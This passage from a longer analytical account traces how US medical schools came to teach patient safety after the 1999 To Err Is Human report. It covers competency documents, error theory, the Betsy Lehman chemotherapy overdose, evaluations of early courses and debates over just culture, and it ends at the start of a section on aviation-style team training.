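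The survey covered one school in a country where, as Pappa and colleagues note, medical schools do not teach safety systematically. Students interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the results may overstate the demand for training. Students also rated their own knowledge, and one who has had a good lecture on error may notice more gaps and give a lower score.

### The lag from paper to classroom

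The table shows the American measurements alongside the changes in research that Stelfox and colleagues recorded in *The "To Err is Human" report and the patient safety literature*. It gives papers per 100,000 medical publications and grants per 100,000 federal biomedical research awards.

| Period | Papers | Grants | Textbooks | Courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before the report | Average of 59 | Average of 5 | Not counted | Not counted |
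| 2000 | Immediate jump | No clear change | Not counted | 16% of internal medicine clerkships lectured on adverse drug events |
| 2001 to 2004 | Five-year average reached 164 | Sharp rise in fiscal 2001; five-year average reached 141 | Not counted | First database entries, for the class of 2004 |
| 2005 to 2008 | Not counted | Not counted | Safety material in 15 of 28 current titles | Explicit curriculum at 25% of schools; some required content at about 67% |
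| 2012 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Explicit curriculum at 45.6% of schools |

Commentary came first, then funding, and courses spread over the following decade. The length of the delay is less certain than this order, partly because the columns count different things. One doctor can write an editorial in an afternoon, but a new required course needs teachers, a place in the timetable and the consent of colleagues who may lose hours. The database also filed courses by graduating class, so an entry for the class of 2004 could describe a course that students took in the autumn of 2000.

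Nobody counted courses before the report, so it is impossible to say how much of the later teaching would have come without it. The textbook citations suggest that the report had some effect. The timing does too, though by 2006 other bodies were also pressing schools to act.

Both surveys appeared in print years after they were conducted, the 2006 survey in December 2009 and the 2012 survey in a journal issue dated March 2020. Between the two surveys, the share of schools with an explicit curriculum grew by about three and a half percentage points a year. At that pace, the share would have passed half in about 2013, some 14 years after the report, but no one seems to have repeated the survey to check.

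## Competency documents that turned the report into teaching goals

*To Err Is Human* set a target for hospitals but gave medical schools only a brief outline of topics. Over the next 25 years, other committees developed lists of core competencies, the abilities a training program expects every graduate to show. Faculty can build courses around these lists and examiners can test students on them, but neither has to unless someone with authority over the program insists.

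### Six competencies from before the report

The ACGME, which accredits residencies, endorsed its list of competencies in February 1999, nine months before the Institute of Medicine's report. It acted with the American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella organization for specialty certifying boards. The ACGME had started the project in 1997 to judge residencies by what their residents could do, as well as by how the programs were organized.

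| Competency | What a resident must show |
|---|---|
| Patient care | Compassionate, appropriate and effective care |
| Medical knowledge | Knowledge of established and developing science, and its use with patients |
| Practice-based learning and improvement | The ability to evaluate one's own care, appraise evidence and keep improving |
| Interpersonal and communication skills | Effective exchange of information with patients, families and colleagues |
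| Professionalism | Commitment to professional responsibilities and ethical principles |
| Systems-based practice | An understanding of "the larger context and system of health care," and good use of its resources for patients |

The definitions do not mention errors, injuries or safety. Systems-based practice was an obvious place for residency directors to teach safety, but the ACGME did not instruct them to. A session on insurance or home nursing would fit the wording as well as one on how accidents happen in hospitals. The ACGME also phased the competencies in slowly, and did not expect its review committees to integrate them fully until July 2006.

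### First responses from educators

The Institute of Medicine's report reached the people who write teaching goals within a year. The Association of Academic Health Centers' *Educating Health Professionals to Enhance Quality and Safety* (2000) collects papers from an annual congress of educators. Its preface names the report as the catalyst for that year's theme. The development of competencies was one of the subjects discussed.

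According to The Scientist's *News Notes*, the AAMC set up an expert panel on quality of care in 2000, partly because the Institute of Medicine had shown that doctors needed to be more aware of patient safety. The panel was part of a four-year-old project that drew up optional learning objectives for medical schools. Its report on teaching quality of care followed in 2001.

### A plan for all the health professions

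The 2001 report *Crossing the Quality Chasm* recommended a summit on how to train health professionals, which the Institute of Medicine held on 17 and 18 June 2002. About 150 people attended, including teachers and students of medicine, nursing and pharmacy, as well as regulators, employers and consumers. They worked in small mixed groups and produced more than 200 proposals. *Health Professions Education* (Greiner and Knebel, 2003) sets out the conclusions of the 18-member committee that organized the summit.

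Educators had much more influence on this committee than on the one behind *To Err Is Human*. The members included David Leach, the ACGME's executive director, and two medical school deans. One of the deans, Joseph Scherger, by then at Florida State University, had also served on the 1999 committee.

The summit committee concluded that clinical education was "in need of a major overhaul," and gave five reasons:

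- Patients were older, more diverse and more often chronically ill, but training had not adapted to them.
- Professionals had to work in teams after graduation, although they had trained separately and nobody had taught them how.
- Schools did not consistently teach students to find and judge research evidence.
- Students had few chances to learn how to analyze the root causes of errors and redesign the systems behind them.
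- Students learned to use advanced medical technology but often got no grounding in managing information.

The five competencies address these complaints in the same order. Every health professional should be able to provide patient-centered care, work in interdisciplinary teams, employ evidence-based practice, apply quality improvement and use informatics. The summit committee started from a list of skills in *Crossing the Quality Chasm* and compared it with earlier lists, including the ACGME's. It wanted one set for all the professions but let each one decide how to apply it.

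### Where safety went

The summit committee put most of patient safety under quality improvement instead of making it a separate competency. Under quality improvement, professionals should learn to identify errors and hazards and to use design principles such as standardization and simplification. Informatics, another of the five competencies, includes using computers to prevent errors, for instance by flagging a dangerous combination of drugs before a patient receives it.

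This arrangement seems reasonable because a hospital can use much the same methods to reduce errors as to reduce delays or waste. Greiner and Knebel describe a team of a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist at Luther Midelfort Hospital in Eau Claire, Wisconsin. In the hospital's data, 56 percent of medication errors happened when patients were admitted, transferred or discharged. After finding that staff used a blood thinner inconsistently, the team introduced protocols for nurses to run and cut the rate of adverse events associated with the drug from 25 to 10 percent.

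The drawback is that a school can teach quality improvement without saying much about error. The summit committee did something similar in its main example, an invented patient called Mrs. Johnson. She has symptoms of diabetes and hears nothing for two weeks after her blood tests, because someone has filed the abnormal results in her chart instead of sending them to her doctor. That is an error by the 1999 definition. But when the committee explained how the clinic had failed at quality improvement, it criticized an out-of-date register of diabetic patients and did not mention the misfiled results.

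The AAMC's next statement, a report by a committee of deans (AAMC, 2004), also concentrated on quality in general. It opens with doctors who fail to use proven treatments, communicate adequately or recommend preventive care. These are failures to give patients the care they need, whereas *To Err Is Human* was about injuries caused by care.

### Accreditation as the main lever

The summit committee made ten recommendations. It wanted schools to face the kind of outside pressure that the 1999 report had planned only for hospitals.

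| No. | Addressed to | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Department of Health and Human Services, foundations | Help the professions agree on common terms and a core set of competencies |
| 2 | Department of Health and Human Services | Bring accreditors, licensing boards and certifiers together to plan how to use them |
| 3 | Accreditors | Require programs to demonstrate that they teach the competencies |
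| 4 | Licensing boards | Move toward periodic checks that licensed professionals have them |
| 5 | Certifying bodies | Require specialists to demonstrate them throughout their careers |
| 6 | Foundations | Pay for regional centers to teach and assess them |
| 7 | The agency that runs Medicare | Fund experiments in interdisciplinary training and practice |
| 8 | AHRQ, foundations | Support research on the competencies and on teaching methods |
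| 9 | AHRQ | Develop measures and report publicly on educational institutions from 2005 |
| 10 | Leaders in education, oversight and practice | Meet every two years from 2004 to review progress |

The third recommendation mattered most for medical schools. The summit committee quoted an earlier review of nine reports on doctors' competencies, which had called accreditation "the most potent lever for curricula reform" in a decentralized system, and many people at the summit agreed. The committee also wanted licensing examinations to cover the same material, because a requirement on schools would have little effect if the examiners ignored it.

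A comparison of accreditation standards in Greiner and Knebel found that the ACGME's standards for residencies addressed all five competencies. The LCME's standards for medical schools addressed patient-centered care, teamwork and evidence-based practice, but not quality improvement or informatics. The omission of quality improvement mattered most for teaching students about error, because that competency contained most of the safety material.

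The plan rested on little evidence. The summit committee acknowledged that "virtually no study" had documented an effect of accreditation, licensing or certification on how clinicians perform or how patients fare. The committee wanted agreement on terms by 2004, but thought building the competencies into oversight could take a decade or more.

According to Medical Economics' *IOM targets doctors*, some doctors worried that stricter recertification would add to their workload and stress, while others in organized medicine said that many of the recommendations were already in place. That claim was partly true of residencies, which were adopting the ACGME's six competencies, but the LCME's standards show that it was not true of medical schools.

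### Unmet Needs

In 2007 the National Patient Safety Foundation, which the AMA had helped launch a decade earlier, created a think tank called the Lucian Leape Institute. *Unmet Needs*, which the institute published in 2010, presents the conclusions of a roundtable on medical education that met in Boston in October 2008 and June 2009. The foundation of The Doctors Company, the malpractice insurer that had disputed the 1999 death toll, supported the work.

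The list of 40 invited experts includes three officials of the AAMC, representatives of the ACGME and the AMA, and the head of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to prepare the licensing examination. It also includes two students, as well as two patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, where Betsy Lehman had received her fatal overdose. Nobody is listed as representing the LCME, although its two sponsors, the AAMC and the AMA, were both represented.

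The roundtable concluded that medical schools were "not doing an adequate job" of teaching what students need to provide safe care. The missing subjects included systems thinking, problem analysis, human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment and working conditions), communication and teamwork. Students also needed help dealing with doubt and fear about errors. The participants accepted that schools taught the technical side of medicine very well, but thought that scientific facts crowded out these skills.

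Much of *Unmet Needs* is about how senior doctors treat students. In the AAMC's surveys of graduating students from 2004 to 2008, between 12.7 and 16.7 percent said that someone had publicly belittled or humiliated them. A student member of the roundtable collected stories, including one about a surgeon who slapped a student's hand away from an operation instead of telling her to move it. A student in that operating room would probably hesitate to point out a mistake. A new lecture cannot solve this problem, so the roundtable's first recommendation was for deans and hospital leaders to change the culture in which students learn.

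The other 11 recommendations cover admissions, teaching and outside pressure. The roundtable wanted schools to:

- train their faculty in safety and reward them for teaching it;
- give more weight to professionalism and an orientation to safety when choosing students;
- treat safety as a science that includes the causes of error, the design of systems, and how to tell patients about an error and apologize;
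- start teaching it on the first day and continue through residency.

It also called for an annual survey of schools, with the results published, and for the federal government to use existing education grants as an incentive.

The Lucian Leape Institute's most consequential request was that the LCME make patient safety an explicit part of the required curriculum and define what every graduate must be able to do. At the time, the LCME left each school to write its own objectives, but its standards did name some required subjects, including eight basic sciences, medical ethics and culturally competent care. The institute's roundtable argued that safety was at least as important as these. The usual reply, that schools should be free to choose their own content, is weak when the accreditor already prescribes so much of it.

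The roundtable was less careful about history, describing the ACGME's six competencies as building on the Institute of Medicine's five, although the ACGME's came four years earlier. It also said that safety had a low to non-existent place in students' examinations, but the summit committee had listed error prevention among the quality topics covered by the licensing examinations for doctors and nurses. Both could be right if the examiners' outline included the subject but very few questions tested it.

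### The AAMC's later lists

In 2013 an expert panel convened by the AAMC made a similar appeal in *Teaching for Quality*. The panel asked schools, teaching hospitals, accreditors, examiners and specialty bodies to include quality and safety in teaching and in the assessments required for a license or certificate.

The following year the AAMC published 13 "entrustable professional activities," tasks that a new doctor should be able to perform on the first day of residency. *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education* (Kutaimy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) quotes the last of them as "identify system failures and contribute to a culture of safety and improvement." This puts systems thinking on a list of everyday clinical tasks, which the ACGME's wording had not clearly done. It is also awkward to assess, because arranging for a student to encounter a system failure is harder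 than arranging to watch one examine a patient.

Before 2018, educators had mostly proposed separate competencies for students and residents. *A Consensus Approach to Identify Tiered Competencies* (2018) reports how a panel of 12 people chose a single set of safety and quality items for medical school, residency and independent practice. The AAMC followed with its own list, *Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* (2019). The list took 18 months to write, according to the AIAMC, an alliance of independent academic medical centers, and the working group included representatives of the LCME and the ACGME.

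The AAMC's *What every doctor needs to know about patient safety* said that the medical community had worked on the subject for decades with no "consensus-based, across-the-board document" to guide it. This somewhat undersells the 2018 panel. Still, the AAMC was calling its list the first road map 20 years after *To Err Is Human*, which suggests that the earlier documents had not given schools a clear common standard.

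Patient safety is one of five domains in the 2019 list. The AAMC's *Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* (2024), the second version, has three: partnership among patients, caregivers and professionals; patient safety; and quality improvement. It treats health equity as a theme throughout instead of a separate domain. Each competency has three levels, for doctors entering residency, doctors entering practice and experienced faculty. For example, a new graduate should be able to describe patients as core members of the health care team, while an experienced teacher should challenge teams that miss opportunities to involve patients.

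The 2024 competencies are the AAMC's most detailed account of what to teach, but they are explicitly voluntary. The AAMC states that it does not intend them for high-stakes assessment or for the accreditation of schools. It suggests that schools use them to find gaps in their courses and to write learning objectives. In 2013, by contrast, its expert panel wanted accreditors and examiners to act.

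### Cause of change or repeated demand

One could read these documents as the real cause of curricular change. The 1999 report asked professional societies to draw up a safety curriculum, but later committees specified most of what students should learn. People from the accrediting bodies helped write several of the lists, and American schools must now teach the basics of patient safety to satisfy their accreditors, much as the Leape Institute's roundtable had asked. The documents could also be read as repeated demands that no school was obliged to meet. The 2010 request to accreditors closely resembles the 2003 one, which would not have needed repeating if the LCME had acted on it.

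The dates rule out the strongest version of the first reading. New York Medical College's required teaching on medical errors began before the AAMC's 2001 report and well before *Health Professions Education*. By 2007–08, about two-thirds of schools reported at least some required teaching on safety. The roundtable was still asking for an explicit requirement in 2010, so most schools were teaching at least some safety before they were obliged to. The documents may have persuaded schools to add this teaching, but so may *To Err Is Human* itself, the press coverage and the example of other schools.

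No survey can separate these influences. Nobody asked schools about safety curricula in the same way before and after 2003, so there is no way to tell whether *Health Professions Education* sped up their adoption. Clerkship directors were surveyed in 2006 and 2012, before and after *Unmet Needs*, but two surveys cannot show whether growth quickened after 2010. *Unmet Needs* also lists 23 institutions that had already begun to make the recommended changes, and several of them employed members of the roundtable. Enthusiasts at those schools may have had as much influence on the document as it had on their courses.

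A 2014 workshop at Wayne State University suggests a more limited role for the documents. Kutaimy and colleagues cite the Institute of Medicine's reports and the AAMC's activity on system failures as reasons for teaching safety to first-year students. But five second-year students had volunteered to develop the session with a faculty adviser, and they had trouble finding time for it until they made it part of the anatomy course. An official list can help volunteers like these justify a course to a curriculum committee, but it is much less useful at a school where nobody wants to teach the subject. *Health Professions Education* cites an analysis of 44 curriculum reforms in which leadership was the factor most often credited with affecting change.

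The wording supports the second reading more directly. Almost every recommendation is about what an organization "should" do, and none of the committees could penalize a school that did nothing. The documents did change what educators meant by safety teaching, from a few phrases under quality improvement in 2003 to a domain of its own in 2019. For the first decade, though, they are better evidence of reformers' goals than of what students learned.

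The ACGME could enforce its competencies in residency programs, and it later began reviewing hospitals to see whether residents took part in safety work. Even so, in 2016 those reviews found that residents often lacked feedback on the problems they reported and had too few chances to work with other professions on fixing them.

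## Teaching materials and the move from individual blame to systems thinking

Many of the doctors who had to teach the new competencies had learned in their own training that good doctors do not make mistakes. These competencies included systems thinking, which means explaining errors by the conditions people work in and preventing them by redesigning those conditions. Teachers needed new material for this, and most of it came from psychology and engineering.

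### Perfection and blame before 1999

*Error in Medicine* (Leape, 1994) described what trainees learned about mistakes and made the main case for changing it. The editor of *JAMA*, which published the article, had hoped reporters would miss it. The article is best known for comparing the death toll to three jumbo jet crashes every two days (retellings sometimes say two every three days), but most of it is about why doctors and nurses dealt so badly with error.

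According to Leape, medical school and residency taught young doctors to strive for error-free practice. Their teachers were mostly specialists and authorities, and authorities were not supposed to err. Doctors treated a mistake as a personal failure, and many kept it to themselves, as the 1999 committee later observed too. Leape cited a survey in which only half of the residents had discussed their most significant mistake with a senior physician.

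Leape called the prevailing approach the perfectibility model. It assumed that doctors and nurses with the right training and motivation would make no mistakes, so hospitals relied on instruction and punishment. They examined errors most visibly at morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss cases that ended in death or complications. Leape complained that these conferences, like incident reports and quality committees, concentrated on the incident and the individual and rarely looked for underlying causes. He cited no study of the conferences, so this criticism seems to rest on his own experience as a surgeon.

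One of Leape's examples is a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient. The hospital would typically tell the nurse to double-check names in future. Someone might notice that the nurse had an unusually heavy caseload that day, but probably nobody would ask whether heavy caseloads were causing other errors, or why safety depended on a check by the last person to handle the drug. Leape thought bar codes, which supermarkets already used, would probably work better than warning the nurse.

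He also argued that telling staff to try harder is unlikely to achieve much when they already do almost all of their work correctly. In one intensive care unit, staff performed an average of 178 activities a day for each patient and made 1.7 errors. They got about 99 percent of their work right, yet 29 percent of the errors could have caused serious or fatal injury.

Leape had less evidence that redesign would work in hospitals. Most of his examples came from aviation and other industries. One of the few from ordinary hospital wards was unit dosing, which spares nurses from measuring out each dose of a drug. He reported that it markedly reduced dosing errors. He also wanted training in any procedure to cover the errors people are likely to make in it. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Lucian Leape Discusses Steps to Achieve Flawless Patient Care*, he later called for all future doctors,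 nurses and pharmacists to learn the basics of error theory in their first year.

### Slips, mistakes and Swiss cheese

The error theory Leape had in mind came mainly from the psychologist James Reason, whose definitions the 1999 committee adopted. It starts from the observation that people do most familiar tasks automatically and use slow, conscious thought only when they meet a problem. Reason and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, classified errors by the kind of mental activity that fails.

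| Level | How it works | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Automatic routine | Slip | A driver setting off on a trip takes the usual road to work |
| Rule-based | A stored rule: if X, then Y | Mistake | A doctor treats wheezing as asthma when the cause is heart failure |
| Knowledge-based | Conscious reasoning about a new problem | Mistake | A doctor with a puzzling case notices only the evidence for the first guess |

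Slips correspond roughly to the 1999 committee's errors of execution, and mistakes to its errors of planning. Slips are the most common errors because people do so much automatically, although a piece of conscious reasoning is more likely to go wrong than an automatic action. Experts rely on automatic routines more than beginners do, so experience does not protect them from slips. Slips happen when something such as fatigue, noise or an interruption diverts a person's attention. More medical knowledge would help with some mistakes, but it would do almost nothing to stop a nurse from forgetting a dose when interrupted.

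Reason also compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, such as a pharmacist's check or an alarm, and every slice has holes. Harm occurs only when the holes line up. *It is time to talk about people* relates this comparison to the latent and active errors that the 1999 committee described, now often called latent conditions and active failures. The comparison is easy to remember, and it gives students a reason to report errors that hurt nobody, since each one reveals a hole.

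Human factors engineers supplied ideas for making systems safer. At Three Mile Island, the operators had gauges that showed low pressure both when the pressure was low and when the gauge was broken, so being more careful would not have told them which it was. The designers' strongest remedy is a forcing function, which makes a dangerous action impossible. For example, a car will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake, and a computer can block an order for a lethal dose. Standardization is a weaker remedy but often an easy one. Leape found it inexcusable that teams responding to a cardiac arrest lost time looking for equipment because each ward kept it in a different place.

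Root cause analysis is the method hospitals most often use to apply these ideas to an accident. A team reconstructs the sequence of events, asks why each step happened, and keeps asking until it reaches conditions the hospital can change. It then recommends changes and names someone to carry them out.

### The Lehman overdose analyzed twice

Betsy Lehman died at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute 18 days before Leape's article came out. On each of four days she had received 4,000 milligrams of the chemotherapy drug cyclophosphamide per square meter of body surface, instead of 1,000. The case was later studied at medical conferences around the world, and the record is detailed enough to analyze it in terms of either individual blame or the hospital's systems.

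Anyone looking for someone to blame would start with a research fellow, a doctor in advanced training. According to court documents cited in Crane's *Who caused this tragic medication mistake?* (2001), the fellow apparently misread the experimental protocol and ordered the fourfold dose for Lehman and for a second patient, who survived. The fellow later admitted to negligent practice, and the state medical board suspended his right to renew his license for three years.

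Lois Ayash, who led the study and had approved the protocol, could also be blamed. Dana-Farber reprimanded her for its "vague and confusing" outline of the treatment and for not finding the overdoses sooner. She admitted she would have recognized them immediately if she had looked at the order forms. Her lawyer said that she had not been in charge of daily treatment and that the overdose had no antidote. The *Boston Globe* wrongly reported that she had countersigned the order and took more than two months to correct the error. Ayash sued both the newspaper and the hospital. In 2005 the state's highest court held that she had no claim over the disclosures about her professional conduct, according to Horty Springer's *Ayash v. Dana-Farber Cancer Inst*.

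Three pharmacists and 16 nurses also received formal reprimands. At least 21 people were therefore blamed, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that one careless person caused the death. The individual-blame response is to punish them, retrain them and warn everyone else to read protocols carefully. But by the time the board acted, the fellow had left for a research post in England, and a new fellow would have worked from the same protocol, with the same checks.

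In a systems analysis, the question is why nobody stopped the error. Glenn notes in *Learning From Disaster* that nurses, physicians and pharmacists all missed it on each of the four days. Crane reports that some staff questioned the dose but assumed others had confirmed it. Conway and Weingart (2005), who both held senior posts at Dana-Farber, describe what investigators found and what the hospital changed in *Organizational Change in the Face of Highly Public Errors*. The table combines these accounts.

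| Stage | What failed | Change at Dana-Farber |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A confusing outline of the doses | Review of new protocols by several professions; standard order templates |
| Order | Poor supervision of a trainee | Rules requiring close supervision of fellows |
| Treatment | Staff assumed that others had checked | Double-checks by nurses; training in new protocols; electronic ordering |
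| Detection | Doctors blamed the reactions on the planned high dose | Teams that review drug reactions; root cause analysis |
| Management | Ineffective error reporting and weak oversight | A stronger quality committee of trustees; reports directly to the board |

The hospital's reviewers used categories from Leape's research group, according to CancerNetwork's *Dana-Farber Institutes New Drug Ordering Rules*. Conway told Relias Media for *Mandatory patient safety training, from the board room to linen room* that Dana-Farber had previously regarded errors as "a people problem, not a systems issue."

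Of these changes, an electronic system that rejects the dose is likely to work better than a double-check by nurses, because it would not depend on anyone's attention. A double-check is the kind of last-minute inspection that Leape criticized, and staff from three professions had just missed the error for four days. Dana-Farber later reported giving more than 800,000 doses of chemotherapy over eight years without a death or serious injury from error. The record is impressive, but it comes from the hospital's own reporting system, and without a figure for earlier years it can't show how much the changes helped.

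### Three early courses

The required course at New York Medical College began in July 2000, eight months after the Institute of Medicine's report. *Teaching Medical Students About Medical Errors and Patient Safety* (Halbach and Sullivan, 2005) evaluated the course's first three years, when 572 third-year students took it during their family medicine clerkship. In the first hour of the four-hour course, a family physician led a discussion of a real error, doctors' reactions to it and how often errors happen. The students also received three to six short articles.

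The other three hours were a simulation for groups of four students. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on camera telling an actor, who played a patient or a parent, about an error a student could plausibly have made. The students had to apologize, take responsibility and try to rebuild trust. They then watched the recordings together and got comments from the actors, teachers and each other, but no grade. With four students per session, the college needed at least 143 sessions in three years, or about 430 hours of a physician's time, which helps explain why clerkship directors elsewhere complained about a shortage of teachers.

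After the course, students rated their awareness of their own strengths in telling patients about an error about one point higher on a five-point scale. Ninety-four percent called the simulation valuable, but only 58 percent found the readings helpful. The course was popular and probably useful, but it mainly taught disclosure. Its definition of error depended on whether skilled peers would have judged the act wrong, and students practiced taking personal responsibility, so a student could have done very well without learning to analyze a system.

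Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia taught patient safety to its third-year students in a single day between clerkships. *Development and Evaluation of a 1-Day Interclerkship Program for Medical Students* (Moskowitz, Veloski and colleagues, 2007) describes the program. The researchers first tested students' knowledge in 2004 with ten multiple-choice questions, and the average score was 36 percent. In 2005, 229 students attended. They heard three 45-minute talks by national experts, and over lunch the dean advised them on how to raise an error with a senior doctor. In the afternoon they chose two one-hour workshops from nine topics. They received the same 21-item questionnaire at the start and end of the day, and 124 students returned both copies.

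| Statement | Agreed in the morning | Agreed in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are a leading cause of death among US adults | 49% | 85% |
| I can speak up if I see an error | 40% | 72% |
| Most errors can be traced to individual physicians | 30% | 11% |
| A few "bad apples" cause most errors | 28% | 12% |
| The head of a care team should always be a physician | 84% | 65% |

Moskowitz and colleagues reported significant changes on 14 of the 21 items. Four of those changes look too small to be significant with the test named in the paper, such as a fall from 13 to 10 percent in the share who thought most errors happened outside hospitals. The changes in the table are large enough to be convincing. But even in the morning, only 30 percent of the students attributed most errors to individual doctors, so the systems view was already fairly familiar to them.

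The University of Missouri–Columbia taught a 10.5-hour course to second-year students in 2003–04 and followed them for a year. *Changing and sustaining medical students' knowledge, skills, and attitudes about patient safety* (Madigosky, Headrick and colleagues, 2006) reports complete answers from 53 of the 92 students. Eight items and an overall knowledge score improved after the course, but not all of these gains lasted the year. Seven items did not change, and five worsened.

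### What the questionnaires could show

A questionnaire given before and after a course can show that students understood its message, but it is much weaker evidence that they believed it. After a day of hearing experts explain that systems cause errors, students know which answer the organizers want. At Jefferson, students' answers changed most on whether errors are a leading cause of death, a claim that depends on the disputed estimates.

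Nie, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students*, found only seven evaluations of such courses published between 1980 and 2009, including the three above. The courses lasted from an hour and a half to 30 hours. All seven research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and none tested whether its questionnaire gave reliable results. Only one study had a comparison group.

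Halbach and Sullivan also used the AAMC's national survey of graduating students. From 2001, students rated whether they felt able to discuss a prescription error with a patient, on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement. The college's class of 2001, which had not taken the course, averaged 2.1. The next three classes averaged between 1.7 and 1.8, while the national average stayed at 1.9. This is better evidence than the college's own questionnaire, because students answered the survey one to two years later and had no reason to connect it with the course. But it is only one question about confidence, and nobody observed the graduates talking to patients.

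Students' behavior was less encouraging. A year after the Missouri course, 76 percent of the 72 students who answered questions about their behavior had observed an error, but only 7 percent had reported one through the hospital's electronic system. They were far more likely to tell other students. A decade later, a three-day course improved students' knowledge but left them reluctant to challenge senior physicians, according to PSNet's *Patient safety education to change medical students' attitudes and sense of responsibility* (2015). The increase at Jefferson from 40 to 72 percent in students who felt able to speak up may therefore not have lasted through their next clerkship. Only 9 percent of the New York students who answered a follow-up survey said that any other third-year clerkship had formally addressed errors.

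None of the three studies was designed to measure harm to patients. Serious errors are so rare in any one student's work that a class of 200 would be far too small to show a difference.

### Careless conduct and just culture

The main objection to the new teaching is that it excuses carelessness. If students learn that systems cause errors, they may conclude that nothing is their fault. Leape anticipated this in 1994, when he wrote that hospitals also need ways to deal with incompetent or impaired doctors. The 1999 committee also wanted people to answer for their actions. Neither said much about how to tell a blameless error from one that deserves blame.

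Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a primer for hospital executives, distinguished human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations of rules. Later versions usually have three categories. Human error is inadvertent, such as drifting above the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behavior is a shortcut that increases the danger, such as doing from memory a task that calls for written instructions. Reckless behavior is the conscious disregard of a substantial risk. According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* (2025), the usual responses are to redesign the system after a human error, coach people out of at-risk behavior and consider discipline for recklessness. The response depends on what the person did, regardless of the outcome.

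In the Lehman case, the fellow made the same error with two patients, and only one of them died of it. This scheme judges conduct, so it would treat the two orders alike, which seems fair. But its categories do not settle what the fellow deserved. Misreading a protocol sounds like human error, yet he admitted negligence, which Marx's first version treated separately. The staff who doubted the dose and let it pass are even harder to classify. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (2025) warns that professional groups disagree about what is acceptable, and that people judge the same behavior more harshly when it ends badly.

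Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading figures in patient safety, argued in a 2009 *New England Journal of Medicine* article that "no blame" was the wrong response to people who repeatedly ignore well-established safety rules. Their main example was hand washing. In *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009), Wachter wrote that most hospitals had compliance rates of 30 to 70 percent, even where there were alcohol gel dispensers every couple of feet. He said his own hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge paperwork, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences.

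*Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) describes several safeguards in their proposal. A repeat offender would face a penalty, such as losing the right to practice at the hospital for a week or two, only after experts had vetted the rule and the hospital had tried education and counseling. The same penalties would apply to doctors, nurses and technicians. The proposal answers the charge that systems thinking excuses everything, at least for a few simple rules.

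Hand washing may not be as clear an example as Wachter thought. When half the staff of a hospital break a rule, they probably share a reason, such as workload or the example of senior doctors. He accepted that further changes to the system would help, including alarms that sound when someone approaches a patient without using hand gel. But hospitals had been making such changes for up to a decade, and few had kept compliance above 80 percent.

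In *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices* (2014), Driver, Katz, Wachter and colleagues surveyed 183 people at hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, about penalties for breaking three safety rules. Patients and senior doctors supported penalties at similar rates. Medical students' odds of supporting them were about an eighth of patients' odds, and residents and nurses were also much less supportive than patients. Perhaps the students had absorbed a decade of teaching against blame, but they may also have thought they were the most likely to be punished. The survey included only 20 patients and 47 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

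### Tools without the science

Another objection is that courses taught the tools of safety without the science behind them. This fits Wears and Sutcliffe's complaint that psychologists and engineers lost influence over the reform. The science matters because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) explains, methods like root cause analysis all assume some theory of how accidents happen, and that theory shapes what the analyst finds. The domino model of the 1930s represents an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person involved. A student using this model could complete an entire form on the Lehman case and conclude that the fellow should have read more carefully, whereas a student who thinks in terms of defenses would go on to find the protocol and the failed checks.

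The early courses support this objection. Nie and colleagues found that none of the seven evaluations explicitly identified a framework behind the teaching. Jefferson's 2004 pilot included a workshop on systems theory, but the organizers dropped it the following year, though they kept one on the systems analysis of medication errors.

Schools can't turn students into safety scientists in four hours, or even 30, but they can more realistically aim to teach doctors to recognize a systems problem and know whom to ask for help. Dana-Farber now works with systems engineers, and an interview in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Five Questions* calls the experience "hugely transformative," partly because the engineers often challenge how clinicians think. Doctors with no training in safety science might find such challenges harder to accept.

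People do not always use the right method as intended. *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (2025), a British study of services that had adopted systems-based investigations, found that staff could still feel blamed and that parts of the organization continued to stress individual accountability.

### How students learn about error now

Recent studies suggest that the older beliefs have not disappeared. *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety Among Final-Year Medical Students and Interns* (2024) surveyed a teaching hospital in Kerala, India, where the students and interns had no formal safety course. Their attitudes to safety were mostly positive, but the idea that errors come from incompetence persisted among them. The Greek students whom Pappa and colleagues surveyed knew little about the types of human error or what contributes to them. According to *Out of this world*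 (2025), which compares surgery with NASA, Britain's National Health Service is still far behind other high-risk industries in adopting a just culture.

Some newer courses require more of students than the early ones did. JOM's *Incorporating the Certified Professional in Patient Safety credential into undergraduate medical curriculum* (2025) describes how an American program built a professional qualification in safety into medical school. Working professionals earn this credential by passing an examination, so it tests knowledge that the ungraded New York course did not assess. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (2026) used video scenes to study how people classify unsafe acts. Similar scenes would suit a classroom because students could compare their answers before they had to judge a colleague.

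Nursing schools seem to have gone furthest in giving students practice. *Risk Governance in Clinical Education for Healthcare Students* (2026) describes a school in Taiwan that created the first incident reporting system specifically for students. It also describes American nursing schools that adopted online reporting forms. Teachers used the reports to revise their courses, and one program shared them with the hospitals where its students trained.

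## Trials of team training borrowed from aviation

A year after their safety course, very few of the Missouri students had reported the errors they saw, and students elsewhere remained reluctant to challenge senior doctors. Airlines had faced a similar problem with junior pilots. They responded with crew resource management, which trains a crew to communicate, share decisions and catch each other's errors. Researchers have tested whether its medical versions reduce patient deaths and injuries, but nobody tested this for the early safety courses.

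### Airline accidents and the 1979 workshop

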